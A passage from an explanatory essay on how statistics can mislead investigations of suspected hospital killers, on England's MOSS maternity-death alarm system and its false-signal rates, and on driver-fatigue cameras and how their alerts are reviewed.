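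Statisticians who criticised the model, the data collection and the multiplication put the probability as high as 1 in 25. If that applied to every nurse, an average of about four nurses in a hospital of 100 would have a record as striking as hers.

Metta de Noo, a doctor, and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, publicly questioned de Berk's conviction in 2006. Dutch law at the time did not treat a new scientific interpretation of old evidence as grounds for reopening a case. According to Gill and colleagues, the crucial step was discrediting the toxicological evidence about the death that had started the investigation. At the 2010 retrial, the judges acquitted de Berk, praised the nurses' efforts to save their patients, and said that medical errors had shortened the patients' lives.

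The judges at de Berk's original trial asked her whether she could explain the deaths, for instance by a heavier caseload or more night shifts. She had no explanation that helped her case. Independent experts later found many possible explanations, but they had access to information about the hospital that a nurse on trial would not have had.

### Was there a crime at all?

Green and colleagues point out that investigators of a cluster of hospital deaths must establish whether anyone killed the patients and, if so, who did. In most murder cases, investigators already know that somebody killed the victim. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a death was a homicide and, if it was, an 80 percent chance that the suspected nurse was responsible. The probability that she killed the patient is then 40 percent. Even proof that nobody else could have killed the patient would raise this only to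 50 percent.

Some striking clusters of deaths will occur by chance. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a more than 93 percent chance that at least one day will have eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1 percent. Investigating a nurse because of a cluster is like picking out that day after seeing the counts. There are many millions of healthcare workers, so a coincidence with a probability of one in ten million will probably happen to some of them. Documented cases of murder by healthcare workers number perhaps a dozen or so a year worldwide. Because murder is so rare, coincidence can still be the more likely explanation even when murder would make the cluster a million times more probable.

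Ruling out chance does not establish murder, because something else may have changed on the ward. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion after a cluster of baby deaths that may have resulted from new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles. On an English neonatal ward, a statistician found the date when deaths began to rise, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the hospital changed its formula milk supplier.

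Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse in Maryland, had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no colleague had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about one in 100 trillion. Bolding had reportedly confessed to two killings during a 23-hour interrogation, but a judge excluded the confession as coerced. The trial judge acquitted her in 1988, finding that the state had shown at most that she was at the scene.

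Laboratory evidence of a crime can have the same statistical weaknesses as evidence from a cluster of deaths. Daniela Poggiali, an Italian nurse, received a life sentence after a pathologist found more potassium than expected in a dead patient's eye and concluded that Poggiali had injected the patient with potassium chloride. Potassium in the eye rises after death, so the pathologist had to estimate the normal level for the time that had passed. Green and colleagues, who describe the case without naming her, write that the estimate came from an unrepresentative sample and had no margin of error. A proper analysis would have included a margin of error, and the patient's result would have fallen within it. A later court heard a fuller analysis and acquitted Poggiali.

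### Deaths that follow the timetable

Investigators need to know that a nurse's shifts were otherwise like the shifts they are compared with, and often they were not. In one hospital, most deaths happened in the morning, when more nurses were on duty. A full-time nurse who mostly worked mornings would therefore see more deaths on her shifts than on other shifts, even if she caused none of them. Hospital procedures can also increase the number of deaths recorded in the morning, because in some hospitals staff officially record a death that happened during the night only when a doctor arrives for the morning shift.

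Green and colleagues illustrate the effect with invented data on 16 suspicious deaths.

| | Shifts | Suspicious deaths | Deaths per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty, morning | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Nurse off duty, morning | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Nurse on duty, other times | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Nurse off duty, other times | 28 | 4 | 0.14 |

There were 10 deaths in the nurse's 15 shifts and 6 in the other 30, so her rate was more than three times as high. A test that ignores the time of day gives a p-value of 0.017, which researchers would usually call significant. But more than half of her shifts were in the morning, compared with 2 of the 30 she did not work. When the test allows for the difference between mornings and other times, the p-value is 0.378, which is no real evidence against her.

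A few doubtful classifications can also change the result. If investigators add one death to each of the two rows when she was on duty and remove one from each of the other rows, the total is still 16, but the p-value falls to 0.031 even after allowing for the time of day, and to 0.0007 without allowing for it.

### Labels that follow the rota

Investigators may make this kind of change without intending to, because whether a death is suspicious is partly a matter of judgement. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists judged the death of a hypothetical child. They were more likely to call it homicide if they read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some pathologists defended using this information. Similarly, an expert who knows that a suspected killer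 was on duty may well judge a death differently.

Suppose 60 patients collapse over 90 shifts on a ward, all from natural causes. A nurse works a third of the shifts (30), and a third of the collapses (20) happen during them. The table shows three ways assessors might decide which collapses to call suspicious.

| How the assessors work | Suspicious, nurse on duty | Suspicious, nurse off duty | Her rate compared with other shifts |
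|---|---|---|---|
| Do not know the rota, call 20% suspicious | 4 of 20 | 8 of 40 | Equal |
| Know the rota, call 30% suspicious on her shifts and 10% on others | 6 of 20 | 4 of 40 | Three times as high |
| Review only her shifts, call 30% suspicious | 6 of 20 | None reviewed | No comparison possible |

Nobody has harmed a patient, but in the second row the nurse's rate is three times everyone else's, entirely because of the labels. In the third row, the assessors could report that she was present at all six suspicious collapses. A statistician who assumed that they had reviewed the whole ward would calculate the probability of this happening by chance as one third to the sixth power, or 1 in 729.

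The case of Ben Geen, an English nurse, resembles the third row. He received a life sentence for two murders and for causing grievous bodily harm to 15 other patients. Gill and colleagues write that after two patients collapsed unexpectedly in February 2004, hospital staff spent a weekend reviewing more than 30 records of patients who had come through the emergency department while Geen was on duty, and gave the police 18 cases. The staff had access to 4,000 records but did not check what had happened when he was absent.

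Other evidence against Geen included a syringe containing a muscle relaxant that police found in his pocket. He said he had taken it home by mistake. Gill and colleagues think his conviction is unsafe, though Gill became involved because the defence approached him. When they wrote in 2021, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, had just withdrawn its refusal to review the case.

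### Reviewers who do not know the suspect

Green and colleagues recommend keeping experts "blind" to anything they do not need to know. A lead investigator would know the whole case and decide what needed examining. A toxicologist would receive the blood samples and the circumstances in which staff took them, but not the names of the patients the suspect had treated. Pathologists would record their opinion on each death before learning who was on duty. This separates the people investigating the suspect from those who decide which deaths count as evidence.

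Investigators can still find a real killer when the review is blind. Suppose the nurse in the example had deliberately caused six further collapses and the assessors, without knowing the rota, recognised five of them. They would label nine collapses on her shifts as suspicious and eight on the other shifts. Her rate would be 2.25 times as high as on other shifts, which is a good reason to investigate further. Biased assessors produced a threefold difference when she was innocent, so an innocent nurse can look worse under unblinded review than a guilty one does under blind review.

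Forensic pathologists in the United States have strongly opposed restrictions on the contextual information they see, arguing that it may be medically relevant and that only a pathologist can judge whether it is. Green and colleagues reply that the court will consider separately whether the patient was in a suspect's care, so if the pathologist has already taken this into account, the court will count the same fact twice. Their proposal would also let pathologists see the context after they have recorded an opinion.

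Blinding would be harder in a hospital than in a fingerprint laboratory. Patient notes contain nurses' names, which somebody would have to remove, and the suspected nurse may have written some of the notes. Most importantly, the assessors need records from shifts when the suspect was absent, just as reviewers of software flags need some unflagged cases in the queue.

Investigators also need a fixed definition of a suspicious event. Green and colleagues describe how epidemiologists define the events they are looking for when they design a study, then choose comparison cases and collect the same information about both. For example, a hospital could decide to review every resuscitation of a patient recorded as stable at the last ward round. Even if the definition turned out to be poor, investigators could not widen it for the suspect's shifts and narrow it for everyone else's.

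Doctors in Liverpool used such a study after five children with cystic fibrosis needed surgery for a bowel obstruction within three months in 1993. The doctors noticed that all five had switched to high-strength enzyme capsules. Researchers compared each of 14 affected children with four others. Treatment at the Liverpool hospital was associated with roughly twice the risk, but the association was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the high-strength capsules. If they had compared only the hospitals, they might have blamed the doctors.

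Green and colleagues want investigators to consult a panel of specialists independent of both the suspect and the hospital. Hospital managers know the ward best, but they may prefer to blame a bad nurse rather than their own staffing decisions. A statistician advising the investigation should have a doctorate or equivalent training, experience with medical data, and knowledge of how earlier cases went wrong. But at Geen's trial, the judge refused to let a statistical expert testify about how the hospital had selected its cases, calling the written evidence merely common sense.

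### The cost of waiting

Such an investigation takes time, and if the nurse is a killer, more patients may die before it ends. The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, shows how serious this danger is. In 2000 a court convicted him of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspected he had killed as many as 250. Other doctors had noticed an unusual number of deaths among his patients, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him.

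The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later suggested that monitoring death rates would have raised the alarm years earlier and saved lives. England has since built a warning system for maternity units based on continuous monitoring. But an alarm alone would not have shown that Shipman was murdering his patients. The police built their case after learning that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour. They then found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their records to make them look ill.

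An early alarm would therefore have been most useful if it had prompted someone to look for this evidence. Green and colleagues add that a thorough search that finds nothing may be strong evidence of innocence. A hospital that treats the cluster as proof loses this chance to clear the nurse.

Gill and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, which they call the "Shipman effect". An official inquiry criticised health administrators for failing to notice Shipman, and they believe this criticism made hospitals quicker to suspect staff such as Geen. As with the two polygraph settings, lowering the threshold for an alarm means fewer missed killers but more false accusations. Green and colleagues argue that better data and statistical methods can reduce both kinds of error.

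As with suspected drug theft, a hospital can protect patients before it knows whether the nurse is guilty. It can temporarily move her to paid work away from patients, which gives it time for a blind review. It should keep recording incidents by the same definition, though a drop in incidents after she leaves may have other causes, such as the hospital sending its sickest patients elsewhere.

### Lucy Letby

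The case of Lucy Letby involves the same conflict between acting early and accusing wrongly. Letby, a former neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*. She maintains her innocence. The Court of Appeal twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024.

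At Letby's first trial, the prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 suspicious events and the nurses on duty for each. Only Letby was present at all 25. Several statisticians object that the chart left out other deaths and collapses on the unit, so jurors could not see how often babies deteriorated without her. Dewi Evans, the retired paediatrician who reviewed the medical records for the prosecution, has said he identified suspicious events without knowing who was on duty. If so, he avoided one of the main biases that Green and colleagues describe, and the pattern deserves more weight. How much more depends on whether he received records of every comparable event and whether anyone changed the list after seeing the rota.

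Besides the chart, the prosecution presented medical experts who testified that Letby had injected babies with air, overfed them with milk, and poisoned two of them with insulin. It also presented her handwritten notes, one of which included the words "I am evil I did this". Letby accepted at trial that someone had given the two babies insulin but denied that it was her. The Crown Prosecution Service has stressed that two juries convicted her and that three appeal judges rejected her argument that the expert evidence was flawed.

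The main dispute is now whether there were any murders. In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists, led by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee, attributed the deaths and collapses it had reviewed to natural causes or poor medical care. The prosecution's experts had used a 1989 paper Lee co-wrote on air in babies' blood vessels, and he said they had misinterpreted it. Critics have also questioned whether the insulin tests were reliable enough to prove poisoning. The panel reviewed the records after the trial and knew what the case was about, so its opinion was not blind either.

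The Criminal Cases Review Commission is reviewing Lucy Letby's convictions. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that on July 17, 2026, the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to make enquiries about one aspect of the original investigation. The police opened a formal investigation on August 21. Officers are reportedly examining an email in which a key prosecution witness gave an account different from his trial evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that in November, Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review, alleging that the defence had not received information about reported clinical safety concerns involving Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert. In early December 2026, the police investigation was still under way and the convictions stood.

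A public inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall examined how the hospital had responded to its doctors' suspicions. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports that she concluded the hospital had completely failed to protect babies, although doctors had repeatedly raised concerns. Three babies might have survived if managers and doctors had acted on those concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after ‘devastating’ report on Lucy Letby hospital* (2026).

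That estimate assumes that Letby was guilty. In a social media post, the academic Martin Paul Eve (2026) quoted a Guardian article noting that the inquiry's report does not mention the doubts about her convictions, and argued that the inquiry should have waited for the commission. But the criticism of the hospital does not depend entirely on her guilt. Managers had to decide what to do without knowing whether she was harming babies. They redeployed her in July 2016, and the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* devotes a chapter to that decision. If the doctors' concerns made harm a realistic possibility, managers could have justified moving her sooner, even if a later investigation had cleared her.

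## England's warning system for maternity units

England's maternity units now have a warning system in which a run of deaths can start an investigation without making anyone a suspect. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, sets out the rules for the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) in *Maternity outcomes signal system standard operating procedures* (2025). MOSS compares baby deaths at each hospital site with the national rate. When a site has an unusual number, its managers have eight working days to check whether the maternity service is safe. The procedures do not require them to find out who was on duty.

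The idea came from Bill Kirkup's investigation of maternity care in East Kent, which recommended in 2022 that the health service find outcome measures that could distinguish signals from noise. According to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*, Kirkup and the statistician David Spiegelhalter were both in the expert group that led the system's development.

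### What the system counts

At its launch, MOSS counted stillbirths at term (from 37 weeks of pregnancy) and deaths within 28 days of birth among babies born at term. NHS England chose these outcomes because poor care often contributes to such deaths and known medical conditions seldom explain them. By July 2026, NHS England's *Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) transparency notice* listed a third outcome, moderate or severe brain injury from lack of oxygen around birth.

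The data on deaths came from the notifications that hospitals already file for every birth. They include the place and date of birth, the length of the pregnancy, whether the baby was stillborn and the date of any later death. Nobody has to decide whether a death was suspicious, so MOSS avoids the problem of experts who label deaths differently once they know the rota. It also holds no record of which staff were present. A manager could still compare the dates with the rota on their own initiative, because the system lists the events behind each signal.

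The fixed definition limits what MOSS can detect. The system is meant to detect poor care during labour, and stillbirths during labour would be the most direct measure. NHS England's *Annex 5*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that hospitals record these too inconsistently, so MOSS counts all stillbirths at term, including those before labour began. It leaves out premature babies, whose deaths depend more on how ill the local patients are. Many babies on a neonatal unit are premature, so MOSS would be a poor way to detect harm confined to such a unit.

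### A cumulative sum chart at one hospital

Deaths at term are so rare that a single month's count tells a hospital almost nothing. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with this by carrying evidence over from one month to the next. NHS England's *Annex 4* gives the formula:

chart this month = chart last month + deaths this month − k

The reference value k is an allowance for the deaths that would have happened anyway. It lies between the expected monthly number, μ0, and twice that number, μ1:

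k = (μ1 − μ0) ÷ (ln μ1 − ln μ0)

At a site where six deaths a year would be normal, μ0 is 0.5, μ1 is 1, and k is 0.5 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.72. As printed, the first formula would let the chart fall below zero in a good year, and starting from that low value could hide a hospital's later deterioration. The standard version of the method stops the chart at zero, as does the example below.

NHS England calculates an amber and a red threshold for each site. For this site, they are roughly 1.6 and 3.5. The deaths in the table are invented.

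| Month | Deaths | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0.28 |
| February | 0 | 0 |
| March | 1 | 0.28 |
| April | 0 | 0 |
| May | 0 | 0 |
| June | 2 | 1.28 |
| July | 0 | 0.56 |
| August | 2 | 1.84 (amber) |
| September | 0 | 1.12 |
| October | 0 | 0.40 |
| November | 1 | 0.68 |
| December | 0 | 0 |

Seven babies died in the year, only one more than expected. The site signalled because four of the deaths fell within three months. If the seven had been spread out evenly, the chart would never have passed 0.6. The site would have needed three more deaths in September to reach red, which would have taken the chart to 4.12. After a red signal, the chart resets to zero so that it can respond quickly to new deaths. NHS England's *Annex 3* warns users that this does not mean the problem is solved.

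The choice of k makes the chart a running tally of the likelihood ratio. A month with two deaths is 2.4 times as likely at a site whose rate has doubled to one death a month as at a normal site. A month with one death is 1.2 times as likely, and a month with none is 0.6 times as likely. Multiplying these monthly ratios together gives 2 to the power of the chart's value, which in August is 2 to the power of 1.84, or about 3.6. Even this figure slightly overstates the evidence that the rate has doubled, because the chart in effect picks the starting month that makes the hospital look worst.

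### A 95 percent chance of what?

According to the procedures, an amber signal means "a 95% chance that the increase in events is real", and a red signal means a 99 percent chance. A likelihood ratio of 3.6 is too low to support these figures. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the rate had doubled would need a ratio of 19 to be 95 percent sure, and a ratio of 99 to be 99 percent sure. A chart that has just reached this site's red threshold gives a ratio of about 11.

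The percentages come from the average run length, the average time a chart takes to give a signal when nothing has changed. NHS England sets the amber threshold at an average run length of 20 and the red threshold at 100. It equates these with false-positive rates of 5 and 1 percent, then subtracts those rates from 100 percent to get 95 and 99 percent.

A run length of 20 means that a normal site has very roughly a 5 percent chance of a first amber signal in any one period. The share of amber signals that are real depends on the base rate, which is how many sites have deteriorated, and the run length does not measure that. Concluding from the run length that 95 percent of amber signals are real is the same mistake many people would have made with the figure of 1 in 342 million at Lucia de Berk's trial.

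The 5 percent chance applies again each period. The period appears to be a month, because NHS England divides each site's expected annual deaths by 12 and plots the chart by month of birth, although the data refresh daily. If so, a normal site would have a more than 40 percent chance of at least one amber signal in a year.

The national total depends on the number of sites. MNSI, which investigates serious maternity incidents in England, refers to inspections of 131 hospital maternity units in 92 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. MOSS may cover more sites. If all 131 were normal, they would produce six or seven false amber signals a month, or about 80 a year, and about 16 false red signals a year. These figures exclude repeat signals, which some sites would produce soon after the first because the chart does not reset after an amber signal.

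Suppose the rate has doubled at seven of the 131 sites, and every site is the size of the one in the example.

| | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a signal, normal site | 20 months | 100 months |
| Average wait, site whose rate has doubled | about 5 months | 10 to 11 months |
| Signals a month from 124 normal sites | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Signals a month from 7 doubled sites | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Signals that are correct | 18% | 35% |

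For 95 percent of amber signals to be correct, the rate would need to have doubled at about 108 of the 131 sites. That could hardly happen, because NHS England compares the sites' rates with their own average over the past three years.

The thresholds are still defensible. Waiting for stronger evidence would mean more deaths at sites that have deteriorated, and the red threshold already takes about twice as long as the amber to detect them. By the table's figures, a check after an amber signal is worthwhile if the benefit at a deteriorating site is more than four or five times the burden of checking a normal one, which seems likely when the burden is some of the managers' time. In Annex 5, NHS England likens MOSS to a smoke alarm that errs on the side of safety. But a chief nurse who has read that the increase is 95 percent certain may treat the unit's staff very differently from one who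 knows that four signals in five could be due to chance.

### The eight-day check

When MOSS raises a signal for a site, it emails everyone registered for that site, including officials outside the trust. The unit's leaders (the heads of obstetrics and midwifery, a neonatal lead and an operations manager) must then complete a form with help from labour-ward staff, and an executive on the trust's board must approve it. The leaders may ask others to gather the data, but they must answer the questions themselves.

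NHS England's *Annex 1* (2025) contains the form, which has 16 main questions about the past three months. Some ask for opinions, such as whether managers and staff work well together and what women who used the service would improve. Others ask for figures, such as the share of new arrivals whom staff assessed within 15 minutes and the share of the most urgent caesareans carried out within about 30 minutes of the decision. The rest cover handovers, risk assessment, training and staff shortages. None of the questions is about an individual member of staff. The form does not replace reviews of individual deaths, which hospitals should continue.

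It also makes a signal hard to explain away. The leaders can record that the data were wrong, that a death was unavoidable or that their specialist hospital treats sicker babies. In each case, the form's instructions are to "remain curious" and carry on with the check.

The leaders then choose one of five conclusions, ranging from no safety issue to a new one that needs a plan. If the plan for a known problem has stalled, they must meet the board within four weeks and get the plan back on track within twelve. A problem without a plan must have one within eight weeks. The board should discuss any safety issue at its next public meeting. If the check finds no safety issue, the leaders send the result to outside officials "for awareness only", under NHS England's *Annex 6*.

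Most of the evidence in the form was not used in the chart, which gives a reviewer an advantage over one who rereads the log used to calculate a drug-theft score. But triage delays and staff shortages are probably also common in hospitals with normal death rates. A reviewer who finds one has identified a problem worth fixing, but has not established that it caused the deaths or that the signal was correct.

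Leaders who completed the 16 questions after an earlier signal can skip them if another comes within three months, because the answers would probably be the same. This exemption is sensible for a second amber signal from the same few deaths, but it seems misplaced when a site goes from amber to red in two months. Leaders can then skip the main part of the check even though the evidence of a problem is much stronger.

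NHS England's conditions for using MOSS include registration, access to data and a culture in which staff can share information "without fear of blame". A hospital can arrange access to data in a week, but it can't arrange trust that quickly, and units where midwives and obstetricians blame each other are also among the most likely to need a check. Cathy Bevens, a safety midwife at Cambridge University Hospitals, one of the first pilot sites, said in NHS England's launch announcement that the check had brought senior leaders onto the ward to talk to staff and had built trust. A press release is unlikely to include bad experiences.

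### Units that review themselves

The people who answer the questions also run the service. They know it best and can act quickly, but they also have the most to lose from finding it unsafe. After an amber signal, only an executive of the same trust has to check their work. After a red signal, someone from outside the trust must challenge the form before the executive approves it, but the unit's leaders choose that person and the same eight days apply.

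Recent experience gives reason to doubt that self-review is enough. Maskery's *Women and babies are 'failed' by NHS maternity services interim report finds* (2026) reported in February that a government-ordered investigation led by Baroness Amos had found maternity services failing families by not admitting mistakes. A national report summarised in Browne Jacobson's *Maternity safety in focus* (2026) recommends giving families dissatisfied with a trust's internal investigation the right to request an independent one.

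Alarm fatigue is also a risk if most amber signals are due to chance. After two or three checks that find nothing, leaders may start to fill in the form from memory. Having an outsider review every amber signal might require 80 or more reviews a year. It would take less work for regional officials to repeat a few randomly chosen checks that found nothing.

### Comparing hospitals with different patients

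MOSS compares every site with the same national rate, allowing only for its number of births. It does not adjust for deprivation, ethnicity or congenital anomalies, although NHS England acknowledges that all three are linked to baby deaths. NHS England argues in Annex 5 that giving some deaths less weight would make the system less sensitive, that the original data could not support a proper adjustment, and that a baby with a congenital anomaly can also receive poor care.

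The national audit of baby deaths does adjust for deprivation and ethnicity, as HSJ's *Twenty-three trusts flagged for perinatal mortality by MBRRACE audit* describes. But Brad Manktelow, an audit author, told HSJ that the audit's rates are not definitive measures of care quality (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). Kirkup had asked for "risk-sensitive" measures, according to NHS Providers' *Independent investigation into East Kent maternity services* (2022).

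There could be many false alarms. If the site in the example cared for many babies with heart defects, its normal rate might be 0.75 deaths a month instead of 0.5. Even with excellent care, it would then trigger an amber signal about every nine months rather than every twenty, and its leaders would have good reason to stop taking the signals seriously.

NHS England is right about sensitivity at a site like this one, but the chart is less sensitive where patients are healthier than average. If a hospital in a prosperous area normally has 0.25 deaths a month and its rate doubles to 0.5, the new rate will look normal on the chart. An adjustment would reveal the change. NHS England could avoid both errors by also comparing each site with its own past, although a small site's past rate would be uncertain.

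An earlier pilot scheme, set up after the inquiry into Harold Shipman's murders, ran into the same difficulty when it tracked death rates among family doctors' patients. According to Spiegelhalter's *The Art of Statistics* (2019), it immediately picked out a doctor with a higher rate than Shipman's. An investigation found that the doctor worked in a south-coast town with many retirement homes and had taken trouble to help patients stay out of hospital at the end of their lives. Publishing the doctor's name with the death rate would have been a serious injustice, whereas the same kind of error in MOSS leads to a maternity unit filling in a form.

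That difference depends on how officials use the signals. NHS England's *Annex 7* states that the wider system for overseeing maternity care will decide which services are outliers, using MOSS alongside other data. If officials start to count signals against a hospital, the lack of adjustment will matter much more, as will the pressure on its leaders to report that all is well.

### First results

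When NHS England launched MOSS, it said a retrospective analysis showed that the system would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, where serious failures later came to light. This has the same weakness as the test in which drug-theft software flagged all 22 known thieves. An entirely normal site would have produced about seven amber signals and one red from 2009 to 2020, the period Kirkup's investigation covered at East Kent. To judge the result, readers would need the dates and colours of the signals, and the number at hospitals that had no scandal. NHS England says it has validated the system to avoid too many signals, but gives no figures.

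Some hospitals have reported no signals since the launch. Oxford University Hospitals' *Perinatal Quality Oversight Model Report* (2026) recorded none in data up to the end of January, and Lavery (2026), in *Maternity & Neonatal Trust Board Safety Report*, reported none to another trust's board in June. About three in four normal sites would go six months without a signal, so neither result is surprising.

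The most informative case so far is East Kent itself. Norman and Buchanan's *Multiple stillbirths at troubled hospital trust* reported a MOSS alert at the Queen Elizabeth the Queen Mother Hospital in Margate, one of the trust's two maternity sites. The trust had registered 27 stillbirths in 12 months, 13 of them at term. Its acting chief executive, Des Holden, said the trust did not know the cause and had commissioned an independent review. A staff member told the reporters that the worst part was the "toxic culture between midwives and obstetricians".

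By contrast, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, had upgraded the service to "good" after a visit in December 2024 and found that women and babies were safe, according to East Kent Hospitals' *Maternity Services*.

The independent review supported the alarm by providing good evidence that the unit needed attention. It examined stillbirths between June 2025 and March 2026 and found that eight babies might have survived with better care, as Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026) reports. The failings had probably affected the outcome in four cases and may have contributed in the other four. This doesn't prove that poor care had raised the rate, because a similar review at a hospital without an alert might also find some preventable deaths.

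However, the evidence came from outside experts who studied individual deaths, and it is doubtful that the eight-day check could have produced it. The review criticised how staff managed high-risk pregnancies, assessed women on arrival, spotted babies who were not growing properly and used interpreters. The form directly covers only assessment on arrival. The other problems largely concern care before labour, which the check is not designed to examine, even though failures there can cause the stillbirths that MOSS counts. Leaders could answer all 16 questions honestly, find nothing wrong on the labour ward and still miss the reason for the signal.

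Deaths continued after the alert and the review. By the end of September 2026, the trust had recorded seven more stillbirths and ordered another review.

NHS England has promised a public report on MOSS twice a year, but no national count of signals or of what the checks found appears to have been published by early December 2026. Those counts alone would not show how often signals are correct, because checks will probably find problems at normal sites too. Every unit must also practise the check at least once a year, whether or not it has had a signal. If units used real figures in these drills and NHS England collected the results, it could test whether checks find serious problems more often after a signal than without one.

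## Cameras that watch drivers for fatigue and distraction

A camera facing a truck driver can flag that driver within two seconds, whereas England's maternity warning system needs a run of deaths to raise a signal and doesn't identify any individual. The case for such cameras is strong, since fatigue plays a part in 10 to 25 percent of road crashes in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021). How much a false alarm harms the driver depends mostly on who receives it. Some systems warn only the driver, some send a clip to an analyst before the employer learns of it, and some add the flag directly to a score.

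### What the camera measures

Driver-monitoring cameras measure behaviour that tends to accompany sleepiness, because they cannot detect sleepiness directly. The most common kind tracks how long, how fast or how often the eyes close, according to Seeing Machines (2020), an Australian company that makes the Guardian system. The company also wrote that many commercial devices have little or no scientific validation, but that its own is an exception.

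Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Guardian sounds an alert when a driver's eyes close slowly and stay closed for 1.5 seconds. It typically sounds a distraction alert after the driver has looked away for four or five seconds. A truck at 100 km/h covers 42 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a much longer delay would make the warning useless, but a shorter one would set off more alerts for harmless behaviour.

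The software also has to distinguish a closing eye from similar movements. Squinting into low sun narrows the gap between the eyelids, and glancing down at the speedometer lowers them. Some glasses interfere with measuring the gap. Seeing Machines trained its software on more than 500 drivers known to have been drowsy, and the software uses the shape of the eyelid, the pupil and the position of the head as well as the gap. Even so, a driver whose head drops towards the lap may be nodding off or reading a text message.

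Distraction detectors rely on similar proxies. A driver in Alabama told Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) that the camera flagged mirror checks before lane changes because it counted a turned face as distraction. Royle (2023), in *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations*, quotes another driver as saying that a colleague received a violation for being on the phone when he scratched his beard. In both cases, the camera may have measured the movement correctly, but the software misclassified it as distraction.

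### Warnings that stay in the vehicle

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to warn drowsy drivers. This requirement began in July 2022 for new vehicle types and in July 2024 for all new vehicles, according to the European Commission (2021). Under Article 6(3), the system may keep only the data it needs, inside a closed loop. It must delete that data immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties. The article has no exception for employers, so a haulage firm should not be able to get a list of drowsiness warnings from a truck's built-in system.

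The article is in a chapter on manufacturers' obligations, so its protection covers what they build into a vehicle. It does not appear to stop an employer from mounting its own camera on the windscreen, though general data-protection law would still apply.

Built-in drowsiness systems must also work without biometric information. Under the Commission's technical rules, they mainly monitor how the vehicle is driven. A tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and drifts more within the lane. The rules for distraction-warning systems allow a camera but forbid the system from identifying the person, according to the European Union.

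To get a drowsiness system approved, the manufacturer tests it on at least ten people. The participants usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on a nine-point scale, and the system should warn them by level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". One way to pass is with an average sensitivity above 40 percent, or above 35 percent on an open road. An approved system may therefore miss more than half of the drowsy episodes in its test.

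The rules require manufacturers to minimise errors in general but set no limit on false alarms. A system that beeped every few minutes could meet the sensitivity requirement. Having no limit would be indefensible if the alerts went into personnel files, but here a false alarm only briefly annoys the driver, so very little evidence is needed to justify an alert. The European Commission also had little choice, since it judged the technology relatively immature.

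False alarms still matter for safety, because drivers may switch off the warnings until they next start the vehicle. A driver can also hear a correct warning and keep driving. *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* reports interviews with 44 people in the trucking industry, who often mentioned the money that fatigue could cost them. Warning the driver alone does not relieve that financial pressure.

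### Analysts who watch the clip first

According to Seeing Machines, its Guardian system first alerts the driver in the cab, then sends footage to a round-the-clock centre, where an analyst classifies it and the centre contacts the fleet if necessary. The driver hears every alert immediately, including those the analyst rejects moments later, because a sleeping driver cannot wait for a review. The employer should hear only about flags that a person has confirmed, since the review delays that report without endangering the driver.

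Seeing Machines' *Fatigue risk persists in commercial transport globally* (2025) reports that analysts verified more than 3 million events in a year from about 60,000 vehicles. This count doesn't show how many flags the analysts rejected, which an employer would need to know to judge the detector.

*Fatigue risk associated with extended off-duty periods and circadian misalignment* (Mouton, Goedhals-Gerber and De Bod, 2025) reports one of the few published figures on false fatigue alerts. Of 8,537 alerts in a South African haulage company's records, 1,823 (21.4 percent) were classed as positive and 6,714 as false. The paper does not name the maker of the alert system.

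The vendor's staff were supposed to review alerts before forwarding them, but Mouton and colleagues report suspicions that they did not do so thoroughly, because so many alerts kept arriving. It is unclear whether these reviewers missed the 6,714 false alarms or caught them. If they missed them, their review was close to nominal. The researchers concluded that the false alarms made it impossible to measure fatigue properly.

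One in five of these fatigue alerts is correct, which is still a much higher share than among hospital drug-theft flags. The better of the two hypothetical reviewers described earlier judges about 90 percent of true flags and 90 percent of false flags correctly. If that reviewer checked 1,000 of these alerts, about 193 true and 79 false ones would remain, so 71 percent of the flags reaching the employer would be correct, compared with 25 percent for drug theft.

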